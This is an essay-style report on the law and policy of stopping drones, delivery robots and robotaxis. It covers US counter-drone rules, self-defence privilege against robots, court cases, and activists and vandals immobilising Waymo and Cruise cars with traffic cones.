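By December 18, 2026, the Attorney General must tell Congress whether local agencies can fully protect critical infrastructure from drones and, if they can't, recommend how to extend counter-drone powers to the infrastructure's owners. To inform that assessment, the rule requires police to record how many requests for protection they receive from infrastructure and airport owners, how many they meet, and why they refuse the rest. Only a few months of these records will be available for the first report.

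By July 1, 2026, the FBI center had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about one in 390 of the roughly 18,000 state and local police agencies in the United States. Agencies may lend trained teams to each other, but demand is high. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports that federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around World Cup venues by June 20.

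Complaints about this have grown since the summer. Twenty-nine governors asked for more training in October (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, makes the same complaint and calls the single training site an unnecessary bottleneck (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026, *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*). It also wants guardrails to keep jammers from interfering with lawful communications.

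Congress has less drastic options than letting owners jam drones. The *Domestic Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems National Action Plan Legislative Proposal* (2022) would have let owners of airports and critical infrastructure use equipment to detect, identify and track drones. Daskal (2025) told senators in May 2025 that Congress had failed to act on that proposal or on the bipartisan bills that followed it. Xavier's *New Rule Proposed To Protect Critical US Infrastructure From Drone Threats* describes a later FAA proposal that would let sites in 16 sectors, such as energy and water treatment, apply for limits on drone flights around them. Such a restriction won't physically stop a drone, but it makes a later decision to stop one easier to defend, because flying where the FAA forbids it is one sign of a credible threat.

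None of these proposals would help a householder, because they apply only to "critical infrastructure", which means systems so vital that losing them would weaken the country.

### Britain, Poland and Ukraine

Britain is about as strict as the United States. Deliberate interference with radio is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and a 2021 law lets the police order someone to land a drone and search people for drone equipment. It gave landowners no similar powers. The police have made serious mistakes. After drone sightings closed Gatwick Airport near London for more than a day in December 2018, officers arrested a local couple who were not involved. The force later paid the couple £200,000 in a settlement and never found a culprit.

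Poland's aviation law goes further, letting police officers and soldiers destroy or take over a drone that threatens people or a protected site. It gives the same power to the staff of "specialized armed security formations", which are licensed guard forces at important sites. Some of these forces are private companies. American infrastructure owners are asking for a similar power.

In late 2025, Ukraine's government began an experimental program that lets companies running critical infrastructure form their own air-defense groups under the direction of the air force. The case for such a program is much easier to make there. A Russian attack drone heading for a power station is meant to destroy it, so *B*, the harm that a warranted stop prevents, is very large. Ukraine's own forces also fly many drones, which is a strong reason to keep the company groups under military coordination.

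Poland and Ukraine have both extended the authority to jam or bring down drones to organizations that have a particular site to guard, a license or a chain of command, and someone who can be held accountable afterwards, but not to individuals who are annoyed by a drone.

### The Newark jammer and the New Jersey drone scare

In 2012 a man driving on the highway beside Newark airport in New Jersey used a GPS jammer to stop his employer from tracking his company truck. The jammer interfered with a ground system at the airport that corrects satellite positioning so that planes can use it to land. FCC investigators traced the signal to his truck, and in 2013 the agency proposed a fine of nearly $32,000.

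The man was trying to block a tracking device a few feet away. He wasn't attacking the airport, and he may not have known that the landing system existed. The case is good evidence against private jammers because a person aiming at a drone a few hundred feet up would need to jam signals over a much greater distance. But a single case can't show how often jammers cause harm like this, and such harm is hard to count because most people whose phones stop working for ten minutes never learn why.

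The second New Jersey episode concerns identification. From mid-November 2024, residents of the state reported mysterious drones at night, sometimes in groups and sometimes apparently the size of cars. On December 16 the FBI, the FAA and the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense concluded in a joint statement that people had seen several kinds of lawful drones, as well as airplanes, helicopters and stars. By then the FBI had received more than 5,000 reported sightings, which had produced about 100 leads. The Transportation Security Administration later attributed some of the best-known sightings to ordinary planes, which can seem to hover when flying straight at the observer. In January 2025 the White House said the FAA had authorized many of the drones for research and other purposes.

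Suppose that each of those 5,000 people had pressed a stop button instead of calling the FBI, and that all 100 leads were drones that warranted stopping. The second assumption is generous, since a lead is only a report worth following up. Then *p* would be 2%, and by the earlier rule the stops would do more good than harm only if *C*/*B* were below 0.02/0.98, meaning that a false stop did less than 1/49 of the harm that a warranted one prevents. A false stop with a jammer near three of the country's busiest airports would almost certainly do more harm than that.

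People who call a tip line lose nothing if they are wrong, and some of them would surely hesitate before firing at something. But in December 2024, the FBI's Newark office and the New Jersey State Police warned that pilots were reporting more lasers in their eyes, from people on the ground who thought they were aiming at drones. A laser can dazzle a pilot during a landing, and pointing one at an aircraft is a federal crime. Laser pointers are cheap and many households own one, so this was in effect a small, unplanned trial of public anti-drone tools, and it put people in planes at risk.

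Professionals also make mistakes. In February 2026, according to members of Congress, the US military used a laser near the Texas border to shoot down a drone that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration launches US counter-drone safety strategy* reports that on November 9 federal agencies announced a joint counter-drone effort, which includes completing a safety assessment of the military's laser system. Lawful jamming sometimes goes as planned. *Secret Service Jammed Drone During Army-Navy Game in Baltimore* (2026) describes agents bringing down a drone at a football game that President Trump attended. But the Secret Service had a known venue, a security perimeter and time to prepare, which somebody who sees a light over the garage does not have.

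### Owners without a remedy

The case against the ban begins with a woman who can clearly see a drone hovering outside her bedroom window in daylight, with its camera pointed in. If she calls the police, they may arrive after it has gone, and they probably have nobody certified to stop it. The SAFER SKIES Act gives her almost no help, because even an agency with a trained officer normally needs 30 days' notice, and the emergency exception covers only an imminent risk to life.

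Lee argues that the federal limits need updating, and for cases like hers she seems at least partly right. The evidence from New Jersey doesn't apply well to such cases. The Newark jammer shows that radio interference spreads, but a fishing net causes no radio interference. The 2024 sightings were mostly of distant lights at night, so they reveal little about whether people can recognize a drone ten feet away. Federal law forbids all of these responses, but the evidence supports the ban on jammers much better than the ban on catching a drone at arm's length.

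An exception still calls for caution. A falling drone can hurt a child in the next garden, and a bullet that misses can hit someone when it comes down. The drone might be inspecting a neighbor's roof with permission, its camera pointed the wrong way for only a few seconds. An exception for drones "at the window" would also need to specify a distance, and people would argue in court about whether the drone was within it, with no reliable record of where it had been.

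Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a police officer who catches a flying drone by hand or with a handheld net needs the full certificate. Netting fixed to a building does not count as an interception, because the drone's operator is supposed to avoid it. The rule governs police, not homeowners, but the distinction seems sensible for both and could be the basis for a compromise. A net over a courtyard or a blind on a window protects the person behind it, doesn't interfere with anyone's radio, and leaves the drone in the air unless its operator flies it into the barrier. But such barriers don't help someone who wants to use her lawn, and they don't discourage the operator from coming back.

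### Identifying a drone instead of stopping it

Since March 2024 the FAA has enforced a rule called Remote ID, which requires most drones that need registration to broadcast an identifying number, their position and speed, and the location of either the operator or the takeoff point. Anyone nearby can receive this on a phone with a suitable app, but only the FAA and law enforcement can match the number to a name.

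Reading these broadcasts is legal because they are meant for the public. That reason does not extend to intercepting a drone's private control link. Under the interim rule, local police may not rely on control signals that a third party intercepted without legal authority, so a citizen cannot justify such interception as a way to help police. A citizen who wants to help can instead use the app, take a photograph and note the time.

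Remote ID can show the woman at the window where the drone's operator is, which a jammer can't. If the app shows him in a parked car two streets away, an ordinary patrol officer can go and talk to him without special training or any risk of bringing the drone down on a neighbor. The flight ends if the operator is willing to land. The visit also leaves a record, which helps if he comes back next week. If a company is flying the drone from a distant control room, there is nobody nearby to talk to, but the registered owner can be fined.

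Remote ID would also have helped in New Jersey. Airliners broadcast their positions too, and free websites show them on a map, so a resident with an app for each could have explained many of the lights in about a minute. A mistaken check harms nobody, and false reports to a tip line are much less serious than dazzled pilots.

The rule requiring drones to broadcast their identity and location has serious gaps. Recreational drones under 250 grams are exempt, and many of them carry good cameras. Someone who intends harm can switch the broadcast off or fake it, so neither a signal nor its absence proves much. Drone hobbyists also object that the broadcast tells any angry stranger where they are standing. One hobbyist challenged the rule on privacy grounds and lost in 2022, when a federal appeals court held that people who fly drones in the open generally can't expect their location to stay private.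 The hobbyists' safety concern is harder to dismiss, because many people in New Jersey were ready to act on a mistake.

Police may be the weakest part of this process. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2024 that local police often knew little about Remote ID and had limited means of using it. A drone's identifying number is of little use to a homeowner if the officer who answers her call doesn't know what to do with it. Teaching patrol officers to look up the number would cost far less than sending them to Alabama for two weeks of training, and would help many more of the people who call.

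## When may a person use force against someone else's robot?

A woman who knocks down a drone outside her window may be committing a federal crime, and the drone's owner can sue her for the damage under state law. State law matters even more for robots on the ground, because the federal aircraft statutes don't protect them. In either case, her best defense is probably the privilege of self-help, which comes from judge-made common law.

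### Belief, necessity and proportion

A robot is a chattel, the legal term for movable property. Deliberately damaging someone else's chattel is normally a tort, a civil wrong for which the owner can claim money. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of common-law rules, includes an exception. A person may damage a chattel if she reasonably believes she must do so to protect her land or belongings, and if the damage is not unreasonable compared with the harm she is trying to prevent. *Man arrested for shooting down a neighbor's drone*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, considers how this exception might apply to drones.

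A person's belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong, as long as someone sensible with the same information might have made the same mistake. Force is necessary only if nothing milder would work, so she may not hit the robot with a bat if closing a gate would keep it out. A related rule on removing intruders requires her to ask them to leave first, unless asking would be useless or the harm would happen before she could ask.

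Froomkin and Colangelo (2015), in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, treat proportion as largely a matter of costs and benefits when only property is at stake. Let *H* be the harm that the robot threatens, *D* the damage to the robot, and *R* the expected harm to bystanders. Force is then roughly proportionate if

*D* + *R* ≤ *H*

with all three estimated as they would appear to an ordinary person in a hurry.

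The earlier inequality, *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, is about the actual results of many stops. A court applies the privilege to one stop at a time, based on how the situation looked to the person who acted. It could therefore correctly excuse a hundred people who each made an understandable mistake, even if together they did far more harm than good.

### When a robot threatens someone's body

People have the most freedom to use force against a robot when they fear it will injure them, because the law values a person far above a machine. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) explains that someone may destroy a robot to prevent a fairly minor injury, although killing a human attacker for the same reason would be a crime. The harm must be happening or about to happen, so kicking a robot that has already hit someone and driven away is retaliation rather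 than self-defense.

Robots sometimes seem to hurt people. An Arizona woman is suing a delivery company, saying its robot struck her repeatedly, and a New Jersey man says one hit him while he was riding a bike (Cortright 2026, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*). If a robot has knocked a pedestrian down and is coming at her again, she could probably break it without having to pay for the damage.

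Harmless robots can be frightening too. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson imagine a tired person walking home alone at night. A delivery robot follows quietly at a constant distance, as it was programmed to do out of courtesy, and then speeds up to pass. The walker thinks someone is stalking her and attacks it. Zhu and colleagues argue that the law could excuse her, although the robot did nothing wrong.

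Zhu and colleagues conclude that people should need less justification for force against a robot than against a person, because people can't yet read robots the way they read each other. In *Rowe v. United States*, a man kicked someone and then stepped back, and the court held that stepping back restored his right to defend himself, because everybody understands that it means the fight is over. Robots have no equivalent signal. But Zhu and colleagues are engineers and computer scientists proposing a rule, and their examples are hypothetical. The argument should also weaken as robots become familiar, since someone who has walked past the same model every day for a year can't easily say that it terrified her.

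They also recommend that robot companies advertise that a person's safety comes before the robot's, even if the robot is destroyed. This would reassure pedestrians, but companies may worry that vandals would quote it to excuse damaging robots.

A Texas lawsuit concerns Rizzbot, a humanoid robot that jokes with people on camera and seems to have been more annoying than dangerous. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Rizzbot vs IShowspeed*, video of a 2025 livestream shows it teasing the streamer Darren Watkins Jr., who punches it less than two minutes in. NDTV's *YouTuber IShowSpeed Sued For Allegedly Causing "Significant Damages" To Viral Humanoid Rizzbot* reports that the robot's owner, Social Robotics, is seeking $1 million and says the robot can no longer walk properly and has lost viewers. Each robot costs more than $15,000 to build, so most of that sum must be for something other than parts.

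Teasing isn't a threat of physical harm, so Watkins would need more than the jokes to claim self-defense. When the robot fell, it automatically tried to stand up again. Somebody wrestling with it might mistake that for fighting back, but a person who attacked first would have trouble using that mistake to claim self-defense.

Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor in Philadelphia, would get little help from the privilege either, because a robot that takes work from couriers doesn't threaten her body, land or belongings. According to Sottile, she says she will block a robot again.

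Emily Ackerman's case is harder to classify because the danger to her in the Pittsburgh crosswalk came from the cars, while the robot only blocked her way. A separate common-law rule, private necessity, lets a person damage someone else's property to escape serious harm but usually requires them to pay for the damage. If a companion had shoved the robot off the ramp and broken a wheel, that would probably have been lawful, but Starship might still have been able to claim the cost of the repair.

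### Trespass and the price of the robot

A robot that rolls across a lawn may be trespassing, but it usually does almost no damage, so *H* is close to zero and breaking the robot is out of proportion. Froomkin and Colangelo apply the same logic to drones in *Self-defense against overflying drones*, a summary of their argument on The Volokh Conspiracy. Merely flying over someone's land never justifies shooting a drone down in a city, because the shot or the falling drone could hit a neighbor. It doesn't justify damaging the drone in the countryside either, because the drone is worth more than the trespass costs the landowner.

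It is often unclear whether the drone is trespassing. Landowners once owned the air above their land without limit, but that rule ended with air travel. Airplanes at 500 feet or higher generally don't trespass, and helicopters may fly lower. Under the Restatement, an aircraft trespasses only if it enters the airspace immediately above the land and substantially interferes with the owner's use of the land. It is uncertain how high that airspace extends for a drone, and a person looking up from a garden can't measure the drone's height.

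Comparing costs also has the odd result of protecting expensive robots more than cheap ones. Suppose a drone is about to smash an $800 greenhouse window and nobody else is nearby. The gardener may knock down a $300 toy to save the glass, but not a $3,000 professional model. Froomkin said in a BRINK interview, *Robot Law* (2016), that "the fancier the drone looks, the less right you have to damage it!" He and Colangelo worry that manufacturers would respond by making cheap robots look expensive.

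This result makes some sense, because destroying a $3,000 drone to save an $800 window wastes $2,200, and the drone's owner could pay for the window instead. But to collect, the gardener has to know who the owner is. If the drone flies off and she can't trace it, she bears the whole loss because the drone was worth more than her window.

### Suspected spying

The Restatement's rule protects land and belongings, and a camera damages neither. The Volokh Conspiracy raises but does not answer the question of whether protecting privacy should also justify force. Zhu and colleagues report that American common law has not yet accepted an invasion of privacy as grounds for self-defense.

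Froomkin and Colangelo think people should have quite broad rights to defend their privacy. Someone who sees a drone overhead can't tell whether it has a camera, a microphone or equipment that captures data from her home's wifi. Even if she knows it is filming, she can't know what the operator will do with the pictures. The drone will be gone long before a court can act, and a leaked recording may do serious damage that no court can repair. Because she has to decide within seconds, they argue, a reasonable person may act on a suspicion that turns out to be false. They would excuse even violent self-help against a drone that wasn't spying, at least while the technology is new and if the risk to other people is small.

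Froomkin and Colangelo also worry that people are too willing to destroy robots. They list this among the problems that the law needs to solve, and they expect courts to excuse too much of this destruction for as long as people remain ignorant about robots.

Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?* quotes a less permissive view from the law professor Ryan Calo, who says that "tort law frowns on self-help and that includes drones". He thinks a person could probably destroy a drone without fear of a claim only if it physically threatened her, someone else or perhaps her property. Calo is describing how courts are likely to rule, while Froomkin and Colangelo are also arguing for how they should rule, so the two positions conflict less than they seem. All three accept force against a drone that is about to injure somebody.

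Froomkin's *Drone Debate* recounts a deeper disagreement he had with Calo in a Wall Street Journal debate. Froomkin argued that drones should need a resident's consent to fly over private property, while Calo wanted society to decide collectively where drones may fly. If Calo's approach prevails and the rules allow flights over a homeowner's garden, she has no trespass to resist and can argue for force only on privacy grounds. The same is already true when a drone films her from above the street. Froomkin and Colangelo compare that drone's operator to a paparazzo, who may have a constitutional right to take at least some pictures.

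A problem with the case for broad self-help is that the less a person knows about drones, the more she may reasonably fear, and the more force the law will excuse. Someone who learns to recognize a harmless model loses part of her legal defense. This is a good reason to give people better information, but it also suggests that courts should be slow to excuse a mistake that a quick check would have prevented.

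### What the shooting cases decided

In November 2014, Eric Joe flew a homemade six-rotor drone near his parents' house in Modesto, California. Three minutes later, a neighbor's son destroyed it with a 12-gauge shotgun. The neighbor, Brett McBay, had told his son to shoot it, according to Lowering the Bar's *Man Ordered to Pay for Shooting Down Trespassing Drone* (2015). McBay said he believed the drone was photographing his three children in his backyard. Joe said it had no camera and that its GPS record put it above his family's land, according to Entrepreneur.

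A small claims court ordered McBay to pay $850, the $700 Joe had asked for plus another $150. Quartz's *Shooting down drones in the US will cost you, rules court* reports that McBay paid but still disagreed with the ruling. The court held in a single sentence that he had acted unreasonably toward the drone "regardless of whether it was over his property or not". Froomkin's *Drone Shooting in the News* (2015) objects that the location does matter, because a shooter should clearly pay if the drone was not over his land.

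The order in *Joe v. McBay* doesn't explain whether McBay's belief was unreasonable, whether he should have tried something milder, or whether a shotgun was too dangerous. Joe had complained that this was the third time shots from McBay's guns had hit his family's house or land, which suggests *R* was high. A small claims ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

*Boggs v. Merideth* looked more likely to set a precedent. William Merideth of Kentucky shot down John David Boggs's drone, also with a shotgun. Boggs sued in federal court for $1,500 and asked the judge to declare that he had been flying in federal airspace, where a landowner may not shoot. He also accused Merideth of encouraging others to do the same. WDRB describes a design with a drone in crosshairs and the word "#DRONESLAYER".

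The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed *Boggs v. Merideth* in March 2017 without deciding who was right. The judge found that Boggs had an ordinary state claim for damaged property, and that federal airspace mattered only as his answer to a defense Merideth might raise, which was not enough to bring the dispute into federal court. Boggs had also cited the federal crime of damaging an aircraft, but the judge noted that this law doesn't give private citizens a right to sue.

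So the case left open where a landowner's airspace ends and whether Merideth had a privilege to shoot. Even a ruling on the airspace might not have settled the dispute, because a state court would still have had to decide whether Merideth reasonably believed he needed to protect his property and whether the damage was reasonable. A lawyers' commentary, *Boggs v. Merideth Crashes On Lack of Jurisdiction*, counts the case among the very few that have raised the airspace question directly.

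### Florida's force clause and a German acquittal

A legislature could answer the privacy question without waiting for the courts, and Florida came close to doing so. The Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 1422* (2025) would have let people use "reasonable force" to stop a drone from spying on them in a private place on their own property if it was flying less than 500 feet above. AVweb's *Florida Bill Could Let Homeowners Shoot Down Low-Flying Drones* points out that the bill didn't define reasonable force. A state can't make a federal crime legal, so a homeowner who relied on the clause might have won against the drone's owner and still faced federal prosecution.

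The 500-foot limit was also a strange choice. From the ground, nobody can tell whether a drone at 400 feet is filming, and a gun is almost the only household tool that might reach it. The bill did not explain what would happen to a homeowner who was wrong about the filming.

The Senate set the bill aside in April 2025 in favor of a companion bill. Both chambers passed the companion unanimously, and the governor signed it in May. The Florida Senate's official summary, *CS/CS/HB 1121*, mentions no right to use force. The new law instead makes it a felony to fly an armed drone and creates criminal penalties for using a drone to spy. It also punishes people who defeat a drone's remote identification in connection with flights over critical infrastructure. Florida chose to punish operators, which is safer for the neighbors but means the person under the drone can only report it.

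In 2019, a court in Riesa, in eastern Germany, accepted that protecting privacy can justify shooting a drone. The drone, which had a live video link, flew over a family's garden, followed the mother around and frightened the children. The father shouted a warning, but the drone stayed. Its pilot was next door, out of sight behind tall hedges. The father then destroyed the drone with an air rifle, and the court acquitted him of criminal damage. Pinsent Masons and Thuringia's data protection commissioner (TLfDI, *Private Kameradrohne über fremdem Privatgrundstück verletzt Privatsphäre*, 2019) both report the case.

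The court relied on section 228 of the German Civil Code, which resembles the American privilege and permits someone to damage a thing that poses a danger if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. The drone was worth €1,500. The court found that the family could not reasonably be expected to put a roof over their garden, and that no gentler method could reach the drone at that height. The hedges around the whole property helped the father's case because they showed how much the family valued their privacy.

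An American court might have ruled differently on the same facts. German law treats privacy as part of a general right of personality, so the father didn't have to argue that spying threatened his land. German rules also banned flying camera drones over homes without the residents' permission, so the flight itself was unlawful. Even so, the commissioner warned that the ruling applied to a single case and that shots into the air can endanger other people. Igor Barabash, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that the ruling was no "free ticket for trigger-happy drone victims" and that leaving the garden would usually be a more proportionate response.

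In 2015, a court in Potsdam gave a sunbathing neighbor a slower remedy than force. *Potsdam District Court says spying on neighbours using a drone* (Burger, 2016) describes how it upheld his claim for an order to keep a camera drone away from his hedged property. According to TLfDI, breaking the order could cost up to €250,000 or lead to detention. That penalty is a much stronger deterrent than an air rifle, but the neighbor had to know whose drone it was to get the order.

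### Would visible markings reduce the need for force?

Froomkin and Colangelo trace most of these problems to uncertainty, which they propose to reduce. They would ban armed robots throughout the United States, removing the most frightening possibility. Every mobile robot would carry lights and markings that show what it can do, such as whether it has a camera or can record sound. It would also have a number in a state or national registry, like a car's, so that a victim could find its owner. Because markings on a small drone are hard to read from the ground, especially at night, drones would carry a radio tag as well. Remote ID now provides some of this information, but not whether a drone has a camera.

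Suppose a woman finds an unmarked drone hovering outside her bedroom window with its lens pointed at her. She can knock it into an empty flower bed with a broom. The drone is worth $1,000, and the expected harm to anyone else is $200. A recording would do her $5,000 of harm, although courts have no reliable way to price that. *H* is then $5,000 multiplied by the chance that the drone is recording, and the force is proportionate if that chance is at least 24%. Because the lens is pointed at her, she could reasonably put the chance at 50%. That makes *H* $2,500, which exceeds the $1,200 for the drone and the bystanders, so the force is proportionate.

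Necessity is the weak point in her defense, because she could close the blind. That would stop the filming at once, and she would lose only daylight. The Riesa court thought a roof over a garden was too much to expect, but a blind is a much smaller burden. She can reply that nobody should have to live behind blinds, and she can't ask the operator to leave because she doesn't know who or where he is. The drone may also already have pictures of her, but if it has been sending them to its operator, breaking it won't get them back. Even if an American court accepted privacy as an interest worth defending, it could rule for or against her.

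Suppose the same drone displays a roofing company's name and phone number, a registration number and a light that means the camera is off. If she can trust the light, the chance that the drone is recording might be 5%, so *H* falls to $250 and using the broom would be disproportionate. It would also be unnecessary, since she can call the company. Froomkin and Colangelo argue that courts should presume force is unreasonable against a robot that carries a standardized declaration that it is harmless.

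If the light shows that the camera is on, *H* rises to nearly $5,000, so force is easier to justify as proportionate. But she also knows whom to call and sue, so force is less necessary than it was against the anonymous drone. The marking would probably help her more in court the following month than at the window.

All of this depends on accurate markings. With these numbers, a "camera off" light stops protecting the drone once about a quarter of the drones displaying it have their cameras on. If a recording would do $20,000 of harm, 6% is enough. Froomkin and Colangelo recognize that even a fairly small number of cheats could ruin the scheme, and they would punish a false marking about as severely as a false license plate. The police can check a license plate against a registry from across the street, but they would have to get hold of the drone to find out whether its camera was off.

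## What happens when anyone can stop a vehicle?

Robotaxis halt when someone stands close in front of them, so any pedestrian in a city where they operate can already stop one without a tool. Polish trains similarly brake when they receive an emergency radio signal, no matter who sends it. People have used and abused both methods for years, so these cases offer better evidence than most of the proposals in this debate.

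### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel disabled driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A coned car would flash its lights and sit in the road until somebody removed the cone. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports dozens of these "coning" incidents over a few months. Most of the city's driverless cars belonged to Cruise, then owned by General Motors, or to Waymo, owned by Google's parent company.

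Neither company would tell reporters why a cone had this effect. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student who had studied similar behavior using open-source data, told NPR that developers can make the software extremely conservative because a safety violation would be so serious. That caution can also make a car stop abruptly or swerve when nothing is wrong.

Safe Street Rebel campaigns against cars and for public transportation. It complained that companies were testing driverless cars on people who had no say. Kerr, in *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones*, quotes a member who called the group "unwilling beta testers". The group also found it funny that a traffic cone could stop a car on which billions had been spent in research.

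The activists' rules were not to cone cars on bus routes or cars with passengers. Kerr watched them run up to one car, see people inside and wish them a good night. Both rules lower *C*, the harm a false stop causes. But the activists allowed coning on any other street, however busy, and Cruise objected that obstructing its cars "risks creating traffic congestion". That was a reasonable point, since the drivers stuck behind a coned car hadn't agreed to the protest. Cruise was in an awkward position to make it, though, because driverless cars were also causing obstructions without being coned. San Francisco's police and fire departments had counted 55 incidents in six months in which the cars got in the way of rescue operations.

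Members wore masks and withheld their names because it was unclear whether coning was legal. The privilege of self-help probably wouldn't cover it, because an empty car at an intersection doesn't threaten anyone's body, land or belongings. But the activists may not have needed a privilege, since a cone doesn't damage the car. The companies could perhaps have sued for losing the use of each car while it was stopped, if they had known who placed the cones.

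Safe Street Rebel started coning cars before a California Public Utilities Commission vote on robotaxis. Despite the protest, the commission voted 3–1 in August 2023 to let Cruise and Waymo carry passengers like taxis at all hours. Later that month, a Cruise car with a passenger collided with a fire truck, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles made Cruise halve its fleet. In October, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. General Motors, Cruise's owner, gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024, while Waymo kept expanding. The department acted after crashes, and it is hard to tell whether the cones made it act sooner.

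### Why pedestrians win against a car that always yields

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), by the transport planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball, explains why people can easily force autonomous cars to yield. It treats a crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers because they can't be sure that the driver has seen them or will stop.

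A simple version of the game shows how much depends on that doubt. Suppose a pedestrian gains *v* by crossing now instead of waiting, and loses *L* if the car hits her. Let *q* be the chance that the car doesn't yield. Crossing now pays when

(1 − *q*)*v* > *qL*

or, after rearranging, when *q* is less than *v*/(*v* + *L*). If being hit is 100,000 times as bad as waiting, *q* has to be below about 1 in 100,000. A human driver who yields 999 times out of 1,000 is still much too dangerous, so she waits. If she is certain that a robotaxi will stop, she goes.

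Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity around driverless cars. One benefit he sees is that this could help turn city neighborhoods into places designed for walking. But a car that always yields to pedestrians is slow in city traffic, which may discourage people from using it.

In practice, *q* never reaches zero for a moving car, because no car can stop for someone who steps out a few feet ahead. It is very close to zero when a person stands in front of a car that has already stopped. Waymo seems to have adjusted its cars where it could. According to SFist, the software has become somewhat more aggressive and human-like over the years, although the cars remain very cautious around crosswalks and still won't move if a person is too close. A pedestrian at a distance may therefore be a little less sure than in 2023 that a car will stop.

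### Passengers who can't drive away

Stopping an autonomous car can strand the passenger inside. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of its passenger, Amina Green. She repeatedly asked them to move. The standoff lasted a few minutes, and even after the men left, the car didn't move until she pressed the support button, KQED reported. Waymo called such incidents "exceedingly rare" and said it was giving about 100,000 rides a week.

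A more violent attack took place in January 2026. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, reprinted from The New York Times, describes how a man punched the windows of Doug Fulop's Waymo, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill him and his two companions because they were paying a robot. They called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo said it would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby, and that the riders would be all right with the doors locked. The software doesn't let riders take the wheel. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on. This distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. The police arrived shortly afterwards.

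Some riders who have been through this still prefer driverless cars. Green felt safer in a Waymo than in an ordinary ride-hailing car, where she had been alone with drivers who watched videos while driving or made her uncomfortable. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, sat in a Waymo in Los Angeles for about five minutes while five men on e-bikes banged on its windows. He thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet, and the car's cameras reassured him.

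Their comparison is fair, but it doesn't address Fulop's objection, which was to one policy that Waymo could change without putting a driver back in the car. The cameras may also be less useful to a rider than Sorman-Nilsson hoped. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes an attack that May in which two vandals shattered the windshield in front of Sherman Watson. He was stuck for about ten minutes, unable to honk the horn or get customer service to move the car. Waymo has refused to give him the video. The police classified the attack as malicious mischief and can't seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wants to press charges.

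Waymo is probably right that these attacks are rare. Its cars gave 15 million rides in 2025, and almost everyone they stop for is crossing the street. In the earlier inequality, *p*, the share of stops that are warranted, must therefore be close to 1, and *B*, the harm a warranted stop prevents, can be a death. So the attacks are a poor reason to make the cars yield less. The problem is that the stop has no time limit, so Fulop's attacker could hold the car for as long as he stood there, even though a pedestrian needs only a few seconds to cross.

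SFist asks whether the car should have tried to get away even at the risk of hitting the man or a bystander. A frightened taxi driver might do that, and a court might excuse it as self-defense. But a company would have to decide in advance whether its cars should take that risk with anyone who stands in front of them, including drunks and confused children. It would also have to trust its software to tell them apart from attackers.

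Leaving the decision to a person takes time, even if it seems safer. In Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in driverless car safety, says Waymo has maintained that its remote staff can't drive the cars in the usual sense and aren't there to protect riders. He doubts that letting call-center workers drive the cars would help much, because a rider in danger would probably need them to react before they understood what was happening.

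Riders can also get caught in other people's quarrels. In Anchorage Daily News' *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024), a restaurant server describes a ride at about 2 a.m. that stopped because two drivers ahead were yelling and throwing things out of their cars. Riders at the time were already asking for better support during and after such incidents. Waymo's staff stayed on the phone with Fulop throughout the 2026 attack, but the rule that kept the car there still applied.

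### Eggs in Denver

Coning has since returned in Denver, where Waymo opened in September 2026. By late November, a man had trapped its cars behind traffic cones and thrown eggs at them more than 30 times, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). His car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor. He may be worried about human drivers' jobs, but nobody has established his motive.

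The district attorney's office did not think a Denver man who trapped Waymos with traffic cones had committed a crime, because he had done no damage, according to Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026). Waymo had to take the cars out of service for a while and spend about $2,000 on cleaning. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) says prosecutors regard this as a civil matter. They are still collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to make him stop. On December 3 it was unclear whether the police could charge him, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

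Police in Philadelphia did arrest Carolyn Marvin, who delayed delivery robots but threw nothing at them. Differences in state law may partly explain the different outcomes. But Marvin was still there when the police came, while the man in Denver drives off before anyone can order him to move. If that pattern holds, the law will fall hardest on people who protest openly and stay to explain themselves.

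### Poland's emergency radio stop

Railways have given many people the power to stop trains for safety, a better reason than protest. Poland's Radio-Stop system lets any train or railway post halt every train within a small radius, according to the country's computer emergency team, cited in The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023). The system does not check whether a command comes from someone entitled to give it.

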